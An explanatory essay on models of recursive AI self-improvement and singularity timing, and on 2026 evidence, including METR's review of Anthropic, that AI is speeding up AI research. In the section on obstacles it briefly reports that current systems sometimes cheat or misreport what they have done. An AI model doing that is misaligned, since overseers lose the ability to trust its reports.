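Hardly anyone expects a real machine to become infinitely capable. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anybody working on these models believes it. An exponential curve can describe a population's early growth very well even though the population later levels off. Similarly, people who use hyperbolic models claim only that a hyperbola might fit AI progress equally well for a while, though that period could still cover a huge range of capabilities.

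### Where the power comes from

To say anything about p, researchers need a theory of how research works. Most of them start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The power λ measures the gain from adding researchers. Doubling their number multiplies progress by 2^λ, so if λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make only about 1.4 times as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The power β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time technology doubles, the percentage growth the same researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β, so a β of 1 halves it.

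With a fixed number of human researchers, the power on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows. Jones explained that technology had nevertheless grown steadily because the population grew. Better technology supported more people, some of whom became researchers.

AI would make that loop much shorter. If a company makes its AI software twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Once AI does all the research, the workforce L is therefore the amount of computing, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. Putting C × A in place of L gives

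dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the supply of computing is fixed, this reduces to the simple equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Self-improvement runs away when λ is greater than β, meaning that growth in the AI workforce more than offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Since p − 1 = β(r − 1) and β is positive, p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

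The two numbers otherwise differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, p is 1.3 but r is 2. Ord uses r for the power called p here, while other papers use r for the ratio, so readers can easily put a number from one paper into another's equation. That mistake wouldn't change whether the model explodes, because both thresholds are 1, but it could badly distort the date.

It is especially easy to confuse p and r when β is close to 1, because they are then nearly equal. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 from a working paper by Chan and colleagues, which makes both p and r about 1.39. That λ is high. It implies that doubling the workforce makes research 2.6 times as fast, whereas λ is at most 1 in Ord's account of Jones's equation. With λ at 1 and the same β, r would be 0.99 and self-improvement would not run away.

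Ord also points out that because A measures efficiency here, the equation describes a rapidly growing number of AI researchers who never get any cleverer. He calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both kinds of improvement and combines their returns into one ratio. In that model, growth keeps accelerating if and only if the ratio is above 1, and the same condition sends technology to infinity at a finite date.

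The supply of computing doesn't have to stay fixed either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, and a technological loop, in which progress in one research field helps others. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, so software research doesn't have to do so alone. In a simple simulation that automates all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, a singularity occurs within six years. People could therefore still be doing most of the economy's work shortly before a singularity.

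### Improvement comes in rounds

In the equations for A above, each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Ord thinks this leaves out an important obstacle. Someone has to design a new AI system, train it and put it to work before it can help build its successor, so capability rises in steps.

He compares this to the howl when a microphone picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that a smooth curve describes them well enough. But a round of AI development can take months or years, and treating growth as a smooth curve can then lead to the wrong conclusion about whether it reaches infinity.

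Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when the generation times sum to a finite total and the improvements sum to infinity. If the generation times had an infinite total, only finitely many rounds would fit before any given date, and because each adds a finite amount, capability on that date would be finite. If the improvements had a finite total, capability would stay finite even after infinitely many rounds.

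The generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total stays finite. Generations of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any number of years. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, starting with a year, the total never passes two years. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many steps.

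The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a runaway of this kind in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals, and he imagined AI taking over the work of designing faster computers while running on those computers itself. If the first doubling took two years, the AI would then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, then six months, then three months, and so on. The series adds up to four years, at which point the computers would be infinitely fast.

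The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time even if the machines don't double in speed every round. The rounds fit if speed grows with the square of the round number, so that machines in the tenth round are a hundred times as fast as those in the first, and machines in the hundredth are ten thousand times as fast. They don't fit if speed grows only in proportion to the round number, which would make those machines ten and a hundred times as fast.

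Solomonoff's model leaves out a lot. For example, chip companies have needed more and more researchers and money to keep up the doublings, and a factory takes time to build however quickly it is designed. But the model does show that the infinity comes from the wait getting shorter each round while the gain stays the same.

Smooth equations can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity. For example, if the speed of improvement is A multiplied by its own logarithm, growth is faster than any exponential, but capability stays finite on every date. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec because he found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world. This case is rare among smooth equations, since it lies between p = 1 and every higher value of p. But when improvement comes in rounds that each take some minimum time,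 accelerating growth normally stays finite on every date.

### A floor of three months

Suppose that Solomonoff's rounds get shorter as before, but that no round can take less than three months.

| Time from start | Capability, no floor | Capability, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3½ years | 8 | 8 |
| 3¾ years | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | – | 512 |
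| 6 years | – | 8,192 |

The two columns match until a few weeks before the singularity, which the floor prevents. Even with the floor, capability doubles four times a year, so it grows sixteenfold annually, whereas it grew by about 40 percent a year before AI took over the research.

Ord thinks it very likely that each round of improvement has some minimum length. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the long first stage of training takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but he expects those rewrites to soon stop producing gains if nobody changes the underlying model. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next, and that the growing burden of checking new systems may slow growth. A company would presumably want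 to test a much more capable system for longer, which would lengthen the round when the equations require it to shrink.

Ord therefore suggests that an explosion could pass through several phases. Growth would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened each round of improvement, and settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter. Eventually it would level off, perhaps at the limits of current chips or training data and well short of any ultimate limit on intelligence.

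Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a smooth equation in which an improvement helps with research only after a fixed deployment time. With any such delay, capability stays finite on every date, however large r is. But capability can still grow very fast. With a delay of three months and their r of 1.386, the logarithm of capability, roughly the number of digits needed to write it down, eventually doubles about every six months. That soon overtakes sixteenfold growth, because the gain per round keeps getting larger instead of staying at a factor of two.

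This is also why doubling times are a poor guide to whether growth is heading for infinity. If every round takes three months but capability rises fourfold in one round, sixteenfold in the next and 256-fold in the one after, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at three months. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which few outsiders could otherwise work out.

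### A certain explosion without a certain date

Even someone who knew that r was above 1 would have trouble predicting the year of the explosion. Li and colleagues show this with a model in which improvements arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies capability, and higher capability makes the next improvement likely to come sooner. The process always explodes if r is above 1 and never does otherwise, but the randomness can change the date a great deal.

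If capability initially doubles roughly every 4.5 months and p is 1.39, perfectly smooth progress would make capability infinite after 16.65 months. If progress comes in jumps instead, the date depends on their size. The last two columns of the table show when an observer could tell that progress was accelerating, and the average time left from then until capability became infinite.

| Size of each improvement | Average explosion date | 90% range | Acceleration detectable | Time then left |
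|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The date is fairly predictable when there are many small improvements, because the differences between them average out, but with a few large ones it depends on when the next one happens to arrive. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, because there's no obvious way to decide what counts as one improvement.

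In this model, uncertainty about the timing does not shrink relative to the time left, even as the event approaches. If each improvement is a doubling, the remaining time is always between about two and seven times the current doubling time. A government that needed twelve months to prepare and wanted a 95 percent chance of being ready would have to start while capability took at least 5.6 months to double, but in Li and colleagues' illustration capability doubles faster than that on the first day.

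Uncertainty about r widens the range of dates further. Using a range of values based on one published estimate, Li and colleagues calculate a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. If it is, and progress is smooth, the median wait is about 17 months, but the wait has a 15 percent chance of exceeding five years and a 7 percent chance of exceeding ten. The *average* wait is infinite because r might be barely above 1.

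The detection times in the table assume an idealized observer who sees every improvement as it happens. This observer knows how fast progress was at the start and exactly what acceleration would look like, and has to decide only once between steady and accelerating growth, with a 5 percent chance of error either way. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs nine of them to decide. By then capability would have risen 512-fold, so people would have noticed the growth even if they couldn't yet tell whether it was speeding up. Real observers see product launches and a few published test results, though they may also have evidence that the model leaves out, such as a company's internal records.

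Even very good measurements might not settle the matter, because a limited run of data can neither prove nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the equation. If some measure of capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, it would seem to be heading for infinity, but Ord notes that growth following this pattern never reaches it.

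Li and colleagues stress that their dates are illustrations, not forecasts. In their model, a company that moved a constant share of its AI workforce from improving AI to other work, such as safety research, would delay the explosion but not prevent it. Moving half would make the explosion take about 2.6 times as long to arrive. To turn the singularity into ordinary exponential growth, the company would have to keep raising the share, to 47 percent when capability reached ten times its starting level and 85 percent at a thousand times. Companies racing each other would find that hard, but no law of growth prevents them from choosing to do it.

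### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that research would slow long before any of this became relevant. The more scientists learn about a natural system, they wrote, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They thought a singularity might happen one day but would be "a very long time coming".

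Their main target was Kurzweil's date of 2045. They argued that nobody could write software with human-level intelligence without a deep scientific understanding of how people think, and that brain science advances irregularly, through unpredictable flashes of insight. They said an accurate brain scan would not be enough, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let you simulate its flight, an example quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*.

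Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained within days that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since he cited only an essay from 2001. His more substantial answer was that the genome contains the instructions for growing a brain, so the brain's basic design can't be more complicated than the genome, and much of its apparent complexity must come from repeating the same patterns. The genome's size does limit how long a description of the design has to be, but a short description can still be hard to find, just as a short computer program can take years to discover.

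Events since 2011 have weakened Allen and Greaves's argument more than Kurzweil's criticism did. Engineers built today's AI systems by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, without first having to understand human thought. The bird example now seems to count against Allen and Greaves, since the Wright brothers flew without simulating a bird. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists building intelligence from scratch among the routes the two men considered, and they thought it unlikely to succeed by 2045.

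The brake may well apply even if nobody needs to understand the brain, because ideas in AI could still get harder to find, which is close to what β measures. But although any β above zero acts as a brake, self-improvement can still accelerate if λ is large enough. To show that self-improvement fizzles out, Allen and Greaves would have had to show that β is greater than λ, and they gave no numbers for either. AI Impacts made much the same complaint without the algebra, arguing that it is hard to predict whether progress will reach a particular point by a particular date using only a qualitative argument that progress is slow and the distance long.

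Naam calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only about 70 percent as intelligent as itself. This would end an intelligence explosion immediately. But the calculation assumes that the AI has no more time than the human team had and that it starts from nothing, whereas engineers normally improve an existing design.

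Research could also get harder slowly at first and faster later. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this happens as a field approaches the limit of its current methods. Halfway to the limit, ideas are getting harder to find twice as fast as at the start, and nine tenths of the way there, ten times as fast. If the gains from self-improvement began three times as strong as this effect and stayed constant, they would feed on themselves for two thirds of the distance and then die down. A new kind of AI could move the limit and restart the process. This seems more realistic than a fixed p, and it means that a runaway could be real but temporary.

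### Finite and still radical

Whether a curve reaches infinity is a poor guide to how much would change. Ord describes two imaginary systems that show this. In the first, the rounds of improvement take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each round multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is the current capability. The rounds don't shrink fast enough for a singularity, but if capability starts at 1, it reaches a 620-digit number after four rounds, which take just over two years. In the second, the rounds shrink very slightly faster, but the improvements are tiny and keep getting smaller. That system reaches infinity after about a century, but halfway through that time it is only about seventy times as capable as when it started.

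A measure of AI performance can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. The time a system works between mistakes, for example, becomes infinite when it stops making them, while the percentage of tasks it gets right only rises to 100. Ord applies this to METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete. An infinite result would mean the system was perfectly reliable on tasks of that kind, but it might still be worse than a person at learning something new.

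A minimum generation time barely changes Kurzweil's forecast, because it never relied on infinite growth. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he compared the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, where densities are finite.

Ord himself warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of its growth. If AI made the research ten times faster, with p unchanged, each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress. In the three years it might take to pass a law, the field would advance as much as it previously would have in thirty.

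## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

A tenfold speed-up of the kind Ord describes would appear first inside a few companies, which have begun to publish figures. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects the main ones. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80 percent by May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI and Google describe AI as part of nearly all their technical work.

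AI clearly does much of the work of building AI. Recursive self-improvement also requires that this work make better systems arrive sooner, which is much harder to measure.

### More code, and how much more research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, provided each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree, and the condition about quality is doubtful. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers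 would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

In September, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart of automated research by objecting that delegating tasks is several steps short of faster progress. A large gain on one task can add much less to overall progress. For example, Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one important operation in the company's Gemini models by 23 percent. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, according to the announcement quoted in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026).

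Randomised trials would be the best way to find out whether AI makes people faster, but they have become difficult to run. METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 20 percent longer when they used AI. METR began a larger trial with newer tools that August. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust its results. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost many of the people whom AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

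In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expected speed to increase more than value. With AI, people can quickly finish many small jobs that they would otherwise have skipped because the jobs weren't worth much.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic avoided some of these problems by measuring how fast the company's models were improving instead of how busy its staff were. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the work of about two and a half full-time people. They saw test scores for unreleased models and records of training, headcount and AI use.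 *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that they neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its AI systems for free.

The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

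| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the wider range by changing other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test tasks varies, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The low end of that range, 1.1, would mean almost no speed-up. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it was.

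METR offered two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are misleading. The difference matters because a 40 percent increase in pace would be much less unusual than a doubling.

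Outsiders who looked only at released models could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public record fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. That explanation is hard to maintain when the newer internal models are included, because they raise Anthropic's earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

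METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase by October 2026. This is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because coding each idea took a day or two, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

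Progress can also speed up because people find a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models came out in 2024, so they were already part of METR's baseline and can't by themselves explain the newer rise. But a comparable advance in late 2025 would affect the scores in the same way as AI-driven research, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause are among the things Anthropic removed.

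The company told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible commercial reason, and a sensible safety one if the information would speed up an industry that is already moving quickly. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the redacted material is less likely to contain decisive proof. METR staff who read it still thought the pace had roughly doubled.

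Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

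Anthropic had reasons to look both fast and careful. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its chief executive had called on the industry in September to slow down, according to the Associated Press (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This matters more for singularity predictions than the doubling itself, because an intelligence explosion needs the pace to keep rising. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that would be most useful for predicting what comes next.

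### Cotra's tenfold speed-up

Cotra thinks the doubling implies a much larger change in the work of individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps:

1. **Algorithms are only one source of progress.** An AI system gets better when its developers train it with more computing power or use that power more efficiently. Computing power has kept growing at its old rate, so better algorithms must account for the whole increase. If they used to provide half of all progress, they must now be improving three times as fast for the total to double. If they provided two thirds, they must be improving two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for doubt about the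 size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
2. **Researchers are only one source of better algorithms.** They also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing power matter equally, so that doubling one of them without the other multiplies progress by the square root of two. To get two to three times the progress from faster work alone, researchers must work four to nine times as fast.
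3. **Ideas get harder to find.** A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help to keep it up, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense is worth more than having ten times as many employees. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside the company. She calls the figure very uncertain, but notes that it roughly matches Anthropic staff's estimate that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast.

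The match is weak support because METR gathered the twelvefold figure from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and its earlier survey suggests that people report larger gains in speed than in value. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that even an earlier reported fourfold figure was very unlikely if it meant that staff did four hours' work in every hour. METR's new evidence makes a large speed-up more believable than it was then, but the estimate of its size depends heavily on the number Cotra's calculation starts with.

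The next table applies her first two steps to different estimates of overall progress, assuming that AI caused all of the increase and that algorithms used to provide between half and two thirds of progress.

| Overall progress | Progress in algorithms | Researchers' working speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.45–1.6 times | 2.1–2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6–1.8 times | 2.6–3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 times | 6.3–9 times |
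| 3 times | 4–5 times | 16–25 times |

METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speedup near 1.3 or near 3, a range that corresponds to researchers working anywhere from 2 to 25 times as fast. The estimate of researchers' speed also depends heavily on the assumption that their work and computing power matter equally. If researchers' work counted for only a third, they would need to be 16 to 27 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

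Cotra writes in her subtitle that "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year" if the acceleration compounds. But her third step makes compounding harder, because AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace. The pace rises again only if that help grows faster than the problems get harder, which depends on r.

### What past research suggests about r

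Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compared how quickly AI software had become more efficient with how quickly the research effort behind it had grown, using the number of published papers as a proxy for effort. On this measure, r is the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of effort. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

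All three estimates are above 1, the threshold for a runaway, but only the 90 percent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.2, lies entirely above it. The intervals for the other two fields include values well below 1.

Software currently doubles in efficiency about every four and a half months. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all the research and r stayed where these estimates put it, each later doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before, and after roughly 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

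If the same calculation is continued, progress becomes infinite about two months after that, so the model must fail at some point, and nobody knows whether it fails before or after the tenfold point. Chan and colleagues say that economists have mostly checked such equations against growth of a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill object that the equation allows almost instant progress with enough researchers. Even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led early work on OpenAI's language models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to run experiments and wait for them to finish.

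The data also have problems. Language-model researchers borrow ideas from computer vision, and companies borrow from universities, so a count of papers in one field misses some of the effort behind its progress. Computing power was also growing quickly during the period, and some of the apparent gains from new ideas may have depended on that growth, which would make the estimates of r too high. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which lowers the estimates.

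Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that includes computing power directly. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85, while the efficiency of language-model software grew at about 1.1, which means it roughly tripled each year. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight in research effort, based on its share of spending, so research effort grew at about 1.15 a year. That puts r at about 0.96, slightly below the threshold.

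Both methods still have a problem, because researchers and computing power grew together in the past, whereas a runaway driven by software alone would have vastly more AI researchers sharing roughly the same chips. If those researchers' work gets only a third of the weight, r must also be cut to a third of its value. The table also shows the result with Cotra's equal weights.

| Source of the estimate | r, before the correction | If work has half the weight | If work has a third |
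|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, lowest of the three fields | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Papers, highest of the three fields | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

Every corrected value is below 1. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates are the ones most often used to support the case for a runaway, made the correction with a weight of a third and drew the same conclusion. Their correction is one of the best arguments against a runaway. Cotra's equal weights also put every value below 1, though the highest only narrowly. With any of these values, a company could not set off a lasting acceleration by automating research on a fixed supply of chips.

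The correction might be too severe, though. Like the equation behind r, it includes the number of AI researchers but not how clever they are. And if better software lets researchers test ideas with less computing power, a fixed supply of chips would limit them less each year.

### Computing power, data and time

The last possibility depends on how large an experiment has to be. Thousands of AI researchers can share the chips a company already has if a small trial reliably shows whether an idea will work in a full-sized model. But if ideas that work at small scale often fail at large scale, trials have to grow along with the models. Better software then doesn't reduce the number of chips a trial needs, because developers also use it to train larger models.

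Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got contradictory results. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that a runaway through software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody yet knows whether they must. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, which mildly favors those who expect such a runaway.

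The size of the potential AI workforce is also a poor guide to how much AI could speed up research, because adding researchers helps less when they are all waiting for the same experiments to finish. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. An AI agent uses perhaps 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a day, so those chips could in principle do the work of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert AI researchers would need no more computing power than today's systems.

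Training data may run short as well. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have got around this in mathematics and programming by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of their answers. The method suits AI research much better than biology, so AI could become superhuman at AI research while improving much more slowly at medicine.

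Another obstacle would be any part of research that AI can't do. If AI made nine tenths of the work instantaneous and left the rest to people, research could go at most ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Davidson and colleagues that sufficiently fast automation can overcome such gaps, but have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate. Current systems still sometimes cheat or misreport what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

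*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the ideas of the METR economist Tom Cunningham, describes how even autonomous AI researchers can run into diminishing returns. A company might do best to have agents make the easy discoveries and then have people look for the harder ones. This would save researchers a lot of time early in each project, but once the easy discoveries were gone, progress would still depend on how fast people worked.

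Finally, a large training run can take three months or more, which would set Ord's minimum generation time. Developers can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how much progress developers will make this way.

### Naam's weak loop

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. If a loop that just sustains itself turns each gain into another of the same size, a loop five to ten times weaker would turn a 10 percent improvement into a further 1 to 2 percent, then a fraction of that. Together, the follow-on gains would add at most about a quarter to the original improvement.

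Naam argues that real AI research is harder than the tests that show such fast progress, and that impressive improvements in test results bring sharply diminishing returns in practice. He adds that companies need exponentially more resources to keep progress going at the same rate, and that better AI may be one of the resources they need just to avoid slowing down. This last point is almost the same as Cotra's third step. Cotra and Naam agree that much of AI's help goes into offsetting the rising difficulty of research, but they disagree about how much is left over to speed up progress.

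Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report five weeks later weakened this argument, at least for Anthropic, but it didn't refute his calculation, because a weak feedback loop can still speed up research. If AI has made researchers ten times as fast but only doubled the pace of progress, the return on the extra work looks rather poor, as Naam would expect. He acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing so too.

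*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists, addresses a similar question. In July, METR (2026) published a note by two of them, Cunningham and Whitfill, on the paper and whether to expect progress to accelerate. The economists define self-sustaining acceleration as a point at which AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper indicates that AI's productivity gains had not reached that point but that newer systems were probably approaching it. In mid-2026, Naam and the economists therefore both put AI below the threshold, though Naam thought it was far below. METR's later evidence from Anthropic fits the economists' view better.

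### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI were speeding up research in general, people should be making discoveries faster. In August 2026, METR checked whether discoveries in public records had accelerated since January. The clearest change was in software security. Developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Firefox's count rose from 210 to 342. In mathematics, researchers posted 743 papers on combinatorics in July, about twice the monthly average for 2025, though a count of papers is weak evidence of their quality.

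METR found no comparable change in the field closest to AI research. It followed seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, and none had clearly sped up. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. In the nanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. AI had made five contributions there, which accounted for a fairly small part of the total gain.

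METR called this somewhat of a puzzle. Companies may keep their best algorithms secret, and Anthropic has limited the help its public models give with building frontier AI, so contests open to anyone could miss much of what happens inside the companies. People have also spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than on chess programs. The records stop in August, before some of the year's most capable systems came out. Still, nanoGPT is one of the few places where outsiders can watch AI do a small version of the work that matters most for runaway AI progress, and a large speed-up in that work ought to appear there eventually.

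### Evidence that could settle it

Much of the disagreement arises because the weight given to computing power affects two estimates. Giving it more weight raises the speed-up of researchers that Cotra infers from METR's report, because if their work counts for less, they must have sped up more to double the pace of progress. But it also lowers r, because the next speed-up of researchers will achieve less. The weighting that produces the tenfold figure therefore also gives less reason to expect the speed-up to compound.

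Growth in computing power complicates both sides' predictions. The low values of r in the table assume a fixed supply of chips, but companies keep buying more. Even if AI could never sustain the acceleration alone, progress could continue at twice its old pace, or somewhat faster, for as long as investors pay for the chips. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's article, is agnostic about an explosion and wonders how much it matters in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. He may be right about AI's abilities, but how well people could adapt depends heavily on whether that progress takes fourteen years or two.

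Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to measure the weights. A company could randomly assign computing budgets to its researchers and see how much less those with small budgets discover. It could also take algorithms found in small trials and test how many still help in very large models. The second experiment needs enough chips for a full-sized training run, so only a few companies could do it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring those companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Economists could use that information to estimate r from current research instead of from papers published when people still wrote nearly all the code.

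## Whether history is a guide to machines that improve themselves

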